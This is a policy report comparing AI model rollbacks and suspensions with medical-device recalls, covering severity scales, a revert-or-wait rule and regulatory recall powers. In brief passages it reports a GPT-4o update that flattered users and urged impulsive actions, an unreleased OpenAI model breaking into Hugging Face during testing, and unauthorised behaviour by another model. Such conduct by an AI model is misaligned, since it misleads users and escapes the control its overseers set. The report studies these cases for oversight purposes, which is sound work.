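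Some of the losses were practical, because people had built their workflows around GPT-4o's habits and GPT-5 gave shorter, more formal answers. Other losses were emotional, and Information Age reports distress among members of a Reddit community for people in relationships with AI models. GPT-4o was known for agreeable and often flattering responses, and four months earlier OpenAI had rolled back an update because it made the model too flattering.

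OpenAI soon gave way, and Altman said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o while the company watched how many did, according to FeedBagel's *OpenAI Reintroduces GPT-4o in ChatGPT After User Backlash Over GPT-5*. Free users did not get this option. The week after the launch, Nick Turley of OpenAI told The Verge, in an interview that TechYes has copied, that the company would want to warn people before it ever retired GPT-4o. OpenAI later announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

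It is hard to say how many people the removal hurt. Turley said that ChatGPT's usage had risen since GPT-5 came out, and he contrasted a vocal group of expert users with a much larger group of ordinary ones. A Reddit community about AI partners is also not a random sample. But rising usage doesn't show that the people who were hurt lost little. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study that found some users grieve when an update changes an AI companion's personality. Such people might also grieve after a rollback, since it changes a model's personality too.

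When retiring a model, a developer can reduce these harms by giving notice and keeping both models available for a period. If the model is dangerous, though, every extra day of notice prolongs exposure to the danger, so the developer has to accept some of the harm that OpenAI's users described.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The most drastic withdrawal came in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and three days later cut off every customer's access to it and to another model, Claude Mythos 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic's 'too powerful' Claude Fable 5 suddenly goes dark after government intervention* (2026). The company apologised for the disruption.

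A US export control directive required Anthropic to suspend access only for foreign nationals, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic probably had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it could comply immediately only by suspending access for everyone. Greenberg Traurig advises other developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

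Accounts differ on the reason for the order. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) that a trusted partner had found. The Hacker News (2026) quotes his post and cites a Semafor report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to the model.

The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) adds that Amazon had first taken its own findings to Anthropic, in which it is a major investor. Amazon's chief executive then spoke to US officials on the day of the suspension, though reportedly about advanced models in general. According to people close to the matter, government agencies had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch days before its release. If Sacks is right, those tests missed the jailbreak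 or the testers thought it acceptable. The Semafor report instead attributes the problem to who had access, which testing the model would not reveal.

An FDA recall entry has a field for the reason, and even the vaguest entries include the kind of problem the firm found. No comparable statement exists for the largest withdrawal of a frontier model so far.

### The episodes side by side

The table lists the seven episodes by date. The delay is the time between the fault reaching users and the first remedy, unless the entry gives a different measure.

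| Episode | What failed | Who noticed | Delay | Action, and who decided | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Training made the model flatter users | Users; testers had felt uneasy before launch | 3 days; 5 to a full rollback | New system prompt, then rollback; OpenAI | Two explanations, one of them detailed |
| Grok posts, July 2025 | An update restored old instructions | xAI or X users | 16 hours | Restriction, then forward fix; xAI | Explanation and system prompt |
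| Claude bugs, August 2025 | Routing, server configuration, compiler | Users | 30, 8 and 10 days | Forward fix for the routing, rollback for the others; Anthropic | Incident log and technical account |
| Removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Retirement without notice | Users | About a week at most | Return for paying users; OpenAI | Remarks by executives |
| Grok images, January 2026 | Weak limits on sexualised images | Outsiders, including regulators | Two weeks or more to the wider ban | Restriction; X, under pressure from regulators | Short statement |
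| Claude Code, March 2026 | Default setting, software bug, system prompt | Users | 34, 15 and 4 days | Two reversals and a forward fix; Anthropic | Technical account |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Disputed | Amazon, by one account | 3 days after release | Withdrawal; the US government ordered part of it | Statement on the suspension |

Only the GPT-4o update clearly involved restoring a model's earlier weights. In the other cases, developers changed settings, instructions, server code or access. A developer that planned only for bad weights would have been unprepared for most of these problems.

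### Who noticed, compared with devices

Outsiders seem to have noticed the problem first in six of the seven episodes, and it is unclear who first noticed the Grok posts. Manufacturers identified the problem in 96 percent of medical device recalls, according to GAO's audit. Much of the difference between device firms and AI developers may arise because a manufacturer probably gets the credit even when a hospital complained first. If AI developers were credited the same way, at least five of the seven episodes would count as the developer's own discovery, including OpenAI's flattering model and Anthropic's bugs.

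Unlike patients with heart monitors, chatbot users can also see the output, compare it with what they got last week, and post it where thousands of others can try the same prompt. Model developers have therefore had many unpaid users detecting problems for them, which may have made their own monitoring look less urgent than it was.

Users can catch only the faults they can see. They noticed flattery, forgetfulness and stray Thai characters. They would have had much more trouble noticing slightly worse advice on drug interactions, because each wrong answer would look plausible and few users could check it. Nothing in the seven episodes suggests that developers would catch such a fault quickly.

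### How quickly developers acted, compared with devices

The delays in the table run from 16 hours to 34 days. Device studies measure a device's age at recall, not how long its fault had lasted, so individual cases are a fairer comparison. Philips' fault went uncorrected for two years, and iRhythm knew about its registration problem for more than four years before it acted.

Central hosting explains only part of the difference, since Philips also ran its program centrally. The visibility of the fault explains more: xAI's update produced Nazi slogans in public and lasted less than a day, while Anthropic's routing error degraded fewer than one request in a hundred for most of August and lasted a month. Most of the model faults also followed a recent change, so the developer could return to an earlier version or setting.

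Two of the slower episodes were slow mainly because the company had to be persuaded that a product working as designed was a problem, not because the problem was hard to detect. Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort on 4 March, and users complained soon afterwards. The restrictions on Grok's image editor came in stages while regulators were already asking questions. iRhythm had also treated its transmission limit as part of the design rather than a problem, calling it a "design limitation". Both delays were far shorter than iRhythm's, perhaps because Anthropic's customers and X's critics were loud and the public could see what they were complaining about.

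### The cases that never become public

There is no register of model rollbacks, so the seven episodes are known only because users complained, a government intervened or a developer chose to explain its decision. The FDA's database, by contrast, contains hundreds of recalls too routine for newspapers to cover, such as the recall of the Siemens applications that lacked clearance.

This selection could distort the comparison in either direction. If a developer detects a bad update within an hour and reverses it before anyone complains, the public probably never hears of it. Leaving out such cases would make developers look slower and less observant than they are. But the selection also omits faults that nobody has noticed or that a company quietly fixed after a year, which would make developers look faster than they are. There is no way to tell which group is larger.

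Too little has been published to estimate even roughly how often developers reverse updates. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT in the year after the model's launch, and it publicly reversed one update in that period, but this is a very small sample from one model. Anthropic has not published how many changes it makes to its servers and system prompts, most of which presumably cause no trouble.

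The detailed accounts are also voluntary, and they come from the companies whose models had the problems. Anthropic says it never lowers the quality of its models to cope with demand, but outsiders cannot check this. Willison (2025), a blogger, welcomed the detail in the 2025 account and quoted the company's remark that it doesn't typically share so much about its infrastructure. xAI explained the July posts in some depth, but X, in its statement on the image editor, said little about how the problem had lasted for weeks.

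Developers may be starting to keep better records. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six new safety incidents and began to introduce an internal process for reporting such problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). This process could record near misses and quick reversals that never reach the news, but outsiders could count them only if OpenAI published the routine entries as well as the alarming ones.

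## How to decide that a fault is serious enough

The health hazard evaluation is the standard method in device regulation for judging how dangerous a fault is. It works best when a product's purpose and expected performance are known, and a general-purpose model has no clear equivalent of either. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks fill part of this gap, but they are more specific about when to release a model than about when to withdraw one.

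### The health hazard evaluation

When a firm recalls a device or is considering a recall, a committee of FDA scientists evaluates the hazard. The regulation, 21 CFR 7.41 (reproduced in FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification*), lists six factors and lets the committee consider others. The FDA also gives its committees a worksheet and written guidance. Manufacturers often do their own evaluation earlier to decide whether to act.

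As an example, the right-hand column shows how the six factors apply to the public facts about the Philips heart-monitoring service, which failed to send some abnormal rhythms to technicians. This is not the FDA's own evaluation.

| Factor | What the committee asks | The Philips fault |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries so far | Has the product already made anyone ill or injured anyone? | 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths |
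| Existing conditions | Do any circumstances make a dangerous situation more likely? | Doctors relied on the service to tell them about serious events |
| People exposed | Which groups use the product, and who is at greatest risk? | Patients with suspected rhythm problems, especially fast and potentially fatal ones |
| Seriousness | How bad could the harm be for these people? | Death |
| Likelihood | How probable is the harm? | Unclear, because the share of events that went unreviewed is not public |
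| Consequences | What could happen immediately, and in the long run? | A missed emergency, or a later stroke from untreated atrial fibrillation |

Only the injuries factor is about the past. A fault that has hurt nobody, such as one an engineer finds in a test the week after launch, can still be a serious hazard. Committees therefore often have to predict harm, and under the regulation they should support their conclusions with scientific documentation or state that they are giving an opinion.

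The FDA uses the evaluation to put the recall in Class I, II or III. It has no formula for combining the factors and sets no percentage for the "reasonable probability" of serious harm that makes a recall Class I, so two careful committees could classify the same fault differently.

The six factors don't include the cost of the recall, which comes up later, in the recall strategy. The eCFR defines that strategy as covering the depth of the recall, the need for public warnings and the checks on whether the recall worked. When drawing it up, a firm also considers how obvious the fault is to users and whether patients would lose an essential product. Judging the hazard separately from the strategy makes it harder for a firm to call a hazard mild because the remedy is expensive.

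### What could replace an intended use

In *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023), its warning letter about the Zio AT heart monitor, the FDA judged the unreadable recordings and the transmission limit against the product's intended use of recording and reporting heart events. It could therefore call both of them failures without proving that either had killed anyone.

The intended use also affects who is exposed to a fault. The FDA had cleared the system for patients outside critical care, but iRhythm's marketing said it suited "high-risk patients". A delayed report might do little harm to someone with occasional palpitations but kill someone with a life-threatening rhythm. iRhythm still miscalculated its hazard evaluations despite having such a standard, but the FDA could check them against it.

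A model developer could run the new and previous versions on the same tasks and treat a clear drop in performance as a fault. This takes little effort and avoids arguments about what the model is for, but it can't reveal flaws the two versions share. A series of small declines could also pass unnoticed unless the developer keeps comparing new versions with an older snapshot.

Developers also publish descriptions of how their models should behave, and users could hold developers to them. But these descriptions are general, so reasonable people will disagree about whether an answer was encouraging or sycophantic.

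For a model, the closest equivalent to a device's performance specification would be a fixed limit on a particular harm, such as a maximum share of dangerously wrong answers on a set of questions about drug doses. Millions of people ask chatbots about medicines, whether or not the developer intended it. Nobody could set such a limit for every use of a general-purpose model, but a developer could probably set limits for the ten or twenty uses where a bad answer is most likely to hurt someone, and compare the model with earlier versions for the rest.

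### OpenAI's rules for models already in service

METR is a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies for managing severe risks. These policies generally use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would be dangerous without stronger safeguards.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. These rules mainly cover whether to build or release a model.

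They are also out of date by OpenAI's own account. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company began replacing the framework in August, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the change to early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

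OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, sets out how the company reviews the risks of models in service. OpenAI documents why the risk of each covered model is acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". It reassesses the risk if it has reason to think that something, such as further training, riskier uses or a serious incident, has materially undermined this justification. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether to update the published risk assessment.

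These are sensible reasons to look again, but the framework does not specify a level of harm at which OpenAI would restrict or withdraw a model. Staff follow an incident response plan to determine an incident's severity, and response teams take action "if necessary", but the framework does not include the severity levels.

The framework is also mainly about catastrophes. Its definition of systemic risk includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a model gave fatal advice in 60 unrelated conversations, that might count as 60 incidents with one death each. OpenAI could still treat this as a severe harm, since the numbers in the definition are only examples, but they suit a cyberattack better than a widespread fault in a chatbot.

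OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers research, internal use, public deployment and incident response. Some of its research safeguards have precise triggers. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically halts the work if monitoring detects that a model has got online. It can also stop a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction. No customer depends on those workloads, so a false alarm does far less harm than it would in ChatGPT.

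### Anthropic's rules and METR's review

Anthropic used to have an explicit rule for withdrawing a model, in the section "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling" of version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025). If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could immediately provide, the company would take interim measures, such as blocking some answers. If those were not enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one.

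Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced this structure in February 2026. Version 3.1 (Anthropic, 2026) has sections on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, but none on restricting deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

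Much now depends on the quality of the risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, says the previous rating was "very low".

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agree that the risk was low, but they attribute this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

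Their review was a fairly light check. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it redacted nothing. Anthropic says that since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, has been able to request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers.

If the reviewers are right, a rating based on limited abilities could become outdated as soon as a more capable model arrives. A "low" rating is also of little use in deciding what to do about a deployed model unless the developer has also decided what it would do at "medium".

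Deciding whether to release a model is easier than deciding whether to withdraw one. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it had to weigh the model's greater persistence at completing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour. After launch, the same behaviour would be just as harmful, but the decision would also have to account for the disruption to users if the model were removed.

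### A rule for reverting or waiting

For ordinary faults, reverting is better than waiting for a forward fix when

(H₁ − H₀) × T > C

Here H₁ is the harm per day from the current version and H₀ is the harm per day from the earlier one. T is the number of days of exposure that reverting avoids, which is the days until the forward fix minus the days the rollback takes. C is the harm that reverting itself causes, including disruption to users and the loss of any improvements in the new version.

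The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose an updated chatbot gives 400 harmful answers about drug doses a day, and the earlier version gave 100. The developer values the average harm at $1,000 per answer. A forward fix will take ten days and rolling back will take one, so rolling back avoids nine days of exposure to the faulty update. Rolling back costs $1 million.

The rollback would prevent 300 × 9 = 2,700 harmful answers, worth $2.7 million, so the developer should revert. Waiting would be better only if the fix could be ready in a little over four days, or if the average harm were worth less than about $370 instead of $1,000. Some people will dislike putting a price on bad medical advice, but a developer also does this implicitly when it leaves the faulty version running.

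Suppose the earlier version is easier to trick into helping with fraud, and the developer considers this as bad as another 250 harmful answers a day. H₀ then rises from 100 to 350. Reverting now avoids the equivalent of only 50 × 9 = 450 harmful answers, and this benefit, worth $450,000, no longer justifies the cost. If H₀ were above 400, reverting would do more harm than good even if it were free.

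The developer also has options besides reverting and waiting. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a range of responses to problems found after release, the most extreme being emergency shutdown. Suppose the developer could block questions about doses within a day. This would cut the harmful answers to 40 a day but deny people many useful answers, at a cost of $900,000. The table compares the options over the ten days until the fix.

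| Option | Harmful answers, or equivalent | Value of the harm | Cost of acting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the fix | 4,000 | $4.00 million | None | $4.00 million |
| Roll back to the safer earlier version | 1,300 | $1.30 million | $1.00 million | $2.30 million |
| Roll back to the less safe earlier version | 3,550 | $3.55 million | $1.00 million | $4.55 million |
| Block questions about doses | 760 | $0.76 million | $0.90 million | $1.66 million |

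Blocking the questions is best on these numbers, though it would not be if the fault affected every subject.

Engineers rarely know exactly how long a fix will take, and planning on the most likely time can lead to the wrong decision. In the original example, with the safer earlier version and no option to block questions, the engineers might expect a fix in three days but see a one-in-four chance that it will take 30. A developer that plans on three days will wait, because reverting would avoid only two days of exposure, worth $600,000. But the average time to a fix is almost ten days, which is long enough to justify reverting.

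A deadline works about as well. The developer could wait three days for a fix and roll back if it is not ready. This plan costs about $1.2 million on average, including the cost of any rollback and of harm above the earlier version's level. Reverting immediately costs $1.3 million, and waiting for as long as the fix takes costs $2.9 million, mostly because the wait has no limit.

### Where the rule breaks down

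Applying the rule requires an estimate of harm per day, and nobody has a good one for rare catastrophes. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of contributing to an attack that kills 50 people. There would be a 90 percent chance of seeing no attack in the first 100 days. A model with a one-in-a-million daily chance would almost certainly also see no attack in that time, but its expected harm would be a thousand times lower. Under the rule, the developer could end up either withdrawing the model or doing nothing, depending on which probability it assumes.

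A harm that nobody measures tends to be counted as zero. The blog post on Anthropic's risk report says that the company found an eleven-month gap in a classifier that filters dangerous content, so it raised one of its past ratings of chemical and biological risk. OpenAI had underestimated what the model that broke into Hugging Face could do, so it was not monitoring that model. Constantin reports that OpenAI has since required monitoring for its most capable training runs. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20 percent to computing costs.

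Some harms also cannot be undone. A developer can compensate users for a week of poor answers but not for a pandemic, and adding up both harms in dollars hides this difference.

A precautionary rule is better in these cases. OpenAI already has one for new capabilities. Its governance framework describes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company could not rule that out. A developer could likewise restrict a deployed model until tests show that a suspected danger is not real. The developer would need specific evidence of the danger, such as a working jailbreak or a failed safeguard, because no one can rule out every imaginable catastrophe.

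### A severity scale for models

A scale modelled on the recall classes could determine when to use the calculation and when to act without it. The time limits here are suggestions.

| Level | Criterion | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reasonable probability of extra deaths, serious injuries or comparable harm, or specific evidence of a route to catastrophe | The model helps a novice to make a biological weapon | Restrict or withdraw within hours, before finding the cause |
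| 2 | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm | The model gives wrong tax advice that users can later correct | Apply the rule and record a decision within three days |
| 3 | Harm is unlikely | Stray foreign characters appear in English answers | Fix on the normal schedule and log the fault |

The most difficult word in the table is "probability". It has to be the probability for the whole population of users. With the 500 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in April 2025, a fault with a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm per user per week would seriously harm about 500 people a week. The probability should also count only the extra harm the fault causes. Otherwise almost every fault in a popular chatbot would be Level 1, because some of its users will come to harm in any given week for other reasons.

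The GPT-4o update that flattered users is a borderline case. Complaints about an irritating tone alone would put it at Level 3, or at most Level 2. But the model also urged impulsive actions, and device evaluators pay particular attention to the people at greatest risk. For a chatbot, these would include users in a mental health crisis. A credible report that the model was encouraging such a user to do something dangerous should move the fault to Level 1. OpenAI's first remedy came after about three days, which is acceptable for Level 2 but too slow for Level 1.

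Grok's image editor is a clearer example. People were using it to make child sexual abuse material, so it belongs at Level 1 and needed a restriction within hours of the first confirmed case. The wider ban took two weeks or more. No faulty update was known to have caused the problem, so a comparison with the previous version might have found nothing wrong. The scale still works because it ranks faults by harm, whether or not the tool works as designed.

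### Whether fixed triggers would backfire

If a Level 1 rating automatically takes a profitable model out of service, employees will feel pressure to find reasons to rate a fault Level 2 instead. They may also avoid running tests that could reveal a serious fault. A cautious employee might make the opposite mistake and withdraw a useful model over a few alarming screenshots. Amodei's argument for flexibility is somewhat persuasive here, since nobody writing a policy can foresee every fault that might appear later.

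It helps if most triggers require an evaluation by a deadline rather than a withdrawal. iRhythm's procedure, for example, required a hazard evaluation whenever a new type of failure appeared in a product already in use. The company skipped one anyway, but FDA inspectors could identify the omission because the rule was in writing. Without a written rule, they could only have disagreed with the company about whether the fault deserved attention.

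OpenAI has begun a similar process for misalignment. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes how cases are to be tracked, investigated and disclosed. Employees are more likely to report a problem if the report leads to an investigation rather than an immediate shutdown.

Automatic action makes most sense where a mistake is easy to reverse. Blocking one category of questions for an afternoon does limited damage if the alarm was false, and the developer can lift the block after checking. Withdrawing a whole model disrupts far more people, so a person should usually make that decision, even at Level 1, if a narrower restriction would contain the danger in the meantime.

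Under-reporting is harder to prevent. The people who rate a fault should not be responsible for the model's revenue, and an outsider should sometimes repeat their work using the original evidence. METR's reviewers had only Anthropic's report, so they could criticise its reasoning but had little means of finding a fault that the company had missed or left out.

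## Who can order a recall or a rollback

A developer can rate a fault as serious and still leave the model running, unless someone else has the power to overrule the developer. The FDA has had that power over US medical devices since 1990 and has almost never used it. The European Commission has a similar power over general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to report serious incidents, but neither law lets the state stop a deployment. When the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it relied on export controls, which exist to keep technology from certain foreign users and have little to do with faulty products.

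### How the FDA gets firms to act

Device firms start nearly all recalls themselves. Manufacturers identified the problem in 3,788 of the 3,934 recalls in GAO's audit. In another 145, the firm recalled its device after the FDA told it that the device did not comply with the law. The FDA formally requested one recall and ordered none.

The firm's main legal duty is to report. 21 CFR Part 806 sets a 10-day deadline for reporting a correction or removal. According to the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, the duty covers hazards that would put a recall in Class I or II, even if a user's mistake caused the problem. For a Class III hazard, the firm only has to keep a record, including its reasons for not reporting. The firm can correct or remove a device without waiting for the FDA's approval.

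The FDA also asks recalling firms when and how they discovered the fault, so it may already have much of the information about detection that is missing from its public entries.

When a firm is reluctant, the FDA mostly relies on persuasion, with mixed results. The one recall it requested was for diagnostic devices that a manufacturer was selling without authorisation. The agency sent a warning letter in November 2022 and a formal request in August 2023, and the recall began later that month. Another firm, whose warming blanket had burned patients, started a recall nine months after the FDA sent it a warning letter.

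Publicity can get a manufacturer to act faster. In 2022 the FDA warned health care providers about a silicone breathing tube that could block a patient's airway, and the manufacturer issued its own safety notice two days later. But the notice only advised customers on what to do if a blockage occurred. The manufacturer did not tell them to stop using the tubes until July 2024, by which time it had received 77 complaints, some about deaths.

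The FDA can recommend changes to a firm's recall plan but cannot require them if the recall is voluntary. Officials told GAO about a firm that wanted to rewrite a device's instructions when the FDA thought the device should be removed. The firm agreed to remove it after emails and several teleconferences. Other firms have resisted contacting patients directly or issuing a press notice. The FDA can publish its own warning, but patients may then get two different accounts of the same fault. GAO recommended that the health department, which oversees the FDA, assess whether the agency needs more authority over these plans. The department said it would consider the idea.

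### The power to order a recall

Before 1990, the FDA could order a recall only if it showed that the device fell short of the state of the art when the firm designed and made it, according to a House report quoted in the Federal Register (1994). A similar rule for AI would be almost useless, because the developer of a frontier model could usually argue that its model was the state of the art. Congress gave the FDA a new power in section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The procedure is in the Code of Federal Regulations (*21 CFR Part 810*).

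The FDA must find a "reasonable probability" that the device would cause death or serious harm to health. Injuries that are temporary, reasonably reversible and not life-threatening don't count. The agency then goes through these steps:

1. It gives the firm a chance to consult with it.
2. It orders the firm to stop distributing the device immediately and to tell health professionals and facilities to stop using it.
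3. It lets the firm ask for a hearing or a written review. A hearing normally takes place within 10 working days of the order, and the decision follows within another 15.
4. It cancels the order, changes it, or amends it to require a recall.

A contested case can therefore take about five weeks to reach a recall order, but hospitals should have stopped using the device at the second step. FDA officials still say the process takes too much time and staff. Much of that work probably comes before the first order, when the agency must gather evidence that could survive a challenge.

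GAO counts four uses of the FDA's power to order device recalls, against a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution, with none after 1992. Bryant (2018), in *FDA Rarely Uses Its Power to Recall Dangerous Medical Devices*, adds a 2008 order against an MRI device made by Nebion. GAO's count is probably more reliable because it is more recent and comes from a formal audit. By either count, the FDA has used the power about once a decade on average, and at most once after 1992.

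Part 810 defines "reasonable probability" as more likely than not, but doesn't say whether this applies to each patient or to all patients together. Suppose a fault has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing any given patient. If the test applies to each patient, the fault would not meet the standard however many people used the device. If it applies to all patients together, the result depends on their number. With 1,000 patients there is about a 1 percent chance that anyone dies, but with a million at least one death is almost certain. A law on AI models that copied this wording would have the same problem as a severity scale, and would need to specify the probability of extra harm across all users.

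The FDA also cannot order a firm to take devices back from individual patients. It cannot order a firm to remove a device from hospitals if removing it would be riskier than leaving it in use, unless an equivalent is immediately available.

### The "FDA Mandated" label on a Siemens recall

RecallCheck's *interventional fluoroscopic x-ray system*, a copy of FDA data, labels a Siemens recall from May 2025 as "FDA Mandated", which seems to contradict the claim that the FDA no longer orders recalls. The recall covers ARTIS icono and ARTIS pheno, X-ray systems that doctors use to guide procedures inside the body. In very rare cases, the radiation dose sensor loses contact with the software, and the system may wrongly report a high dose.

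The label probably refers to a different law. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ARTIS icono* (2025) gives the cause as "Radiation Control for Health and Safety Act". FDA's *Corrective Actions for Electronic Products* explains that a manufacturer whose product has a radiation safety defect must notify the FDA immediately, warn buyers, and either repair or replace the product for free or refund it. The manufacturer must also get the FDA's approval for its plan. The law therefore required Siemens to act even without an FDA order under section 518(e).

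Two other records fit this explanation. GAO's audit came out seven months after the Siemens recall began and still gives 1992 as the year of the last ordered recall. *FDA recall Z-1288-2021* covers an earlier Siemens system of the same type, whose imaging computer sometimes shut down unnecessarily. That fault did not involve the radiation dose, and the entry is labeled "Voluntary: Firm initiated". Researchers who count ordered recalls by these labels would include some that the FDA never ordered. The effect on studies of AI devices would be small, since Chen and colleagues found the radiation code on only one of their 162 recalls.

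Radiation law gives the FDA control over recall plans, which it lacks for other devices, and doesn't require the agency to show first that serious harm is more likely than not. In some ways this is a better template for AI than section 518(e). But the manufacturer's duty depends on a recognisable defect, often a breach of a published performance standard, and few such standards exist for general-purpose models. Requiring the regulator to approve a rollback plan in advance would also be a mistake for hosted models. A developer that can restore an earlier version within hours should do so and explain the decision to the regulator afterwards.

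### Powers under EU device law

National authorities in the European Union can act against a device on weaker evidence than the FDA needs. The table compares Part 810 with *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), as originally adopted.

| | United States, Part 810 | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Death or serious harm is more likely than not | The device presents an unacceptable risk to health or safety |
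| First measure | Order to stop distribution and use | Demand that the firm correct, restrict, withdraw or recall the device by a set date |
| Firm's chance to respond | Consultation before the order, hearing after it | Before the measure, or as soon as possible afterwards in urgent cases |
| Breaches without unacceptable risk | Not covered | The authority can demand a fix, and restrict or recall the device if the firm fails to provide one |

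If the firm does not act in time, the authority can restrict, withdraw or recall the device on its own national market. The other member states must then take matching measures unless one of them or the Commission objects within two months. The Commission reviews a disputed measure, and if it does not decide within eight months of the original notification, the measure counts as justified.

A member state can also take preventive measures over a "potential risk" and apply them to a whole category of devices. Category-wide measures would suit a fault that several AI products share, for example one in their common underlying model. To limit abuse, the authority must state the exact grounds for any measure and lift it once the firm shows that it has fixed the problem.

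### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 creates comparable powers over general-purpose models but gives them to the Commission instead of national authorities. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

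The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk (roughly, a model capable enough to cause large-scale harm) offers to take certain measures, the Commission can make the offer binding. Those measures could include a rollback, although Article 93 doesn't mention rollbacks.

Article 93 is vague about when the Commission may request a recall. To request measures against a systemic risk, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" based on an evaluation of the model. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall adds no condition to the general requirement that a request be necessary and appropriate. It would be odd if the Commission needed less evidence to request a recall than to request better safeguards, so a court might well apply the stricter condition to both clauses.

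Providers' obligations for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. By early December 2026, it had held its recall power for four months, too short a time to judge how it will use that power. Models already on the market when the obligations began have until August 2027 to comply.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers sets deadlines for the first report, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. These deadlines start when the provider learns of its model's involvement, whereas the 10-day deadline in Part 806 starts only when the firm begins a correction or removal.

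### California, New York and the US government

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition mainly covers catastrophes, stolen model weights and loss of control, so ordinary bad advice from a chatbot would rarely qualify.

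SB 53 does not let California order a developer to withdraw a model, but the state can apply pressure indirectly. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that broke a promise in its framework to withdraw a model under certain conditions could face this penalty. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies contain few such promises, and the law may discourage developers from adding more.

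New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, and they will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

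| Law | Deadline for reporting incidents | Power to stop a deployment |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | The Commission can demand restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | None |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | None |
| US export controls | None for safety incidents | The government can cut off foreign users |

The federal government has ways to act besides export controls, though it designed none of them for recalling models. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete AI models as part of consumer protection settlements. In 2021, for example, the photo app Everalbum had to delete face recognition models developed from users' photos. However, an executive order of December 2025 directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which could threaten even the reporting duties.

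### Governments that blocked an AI service

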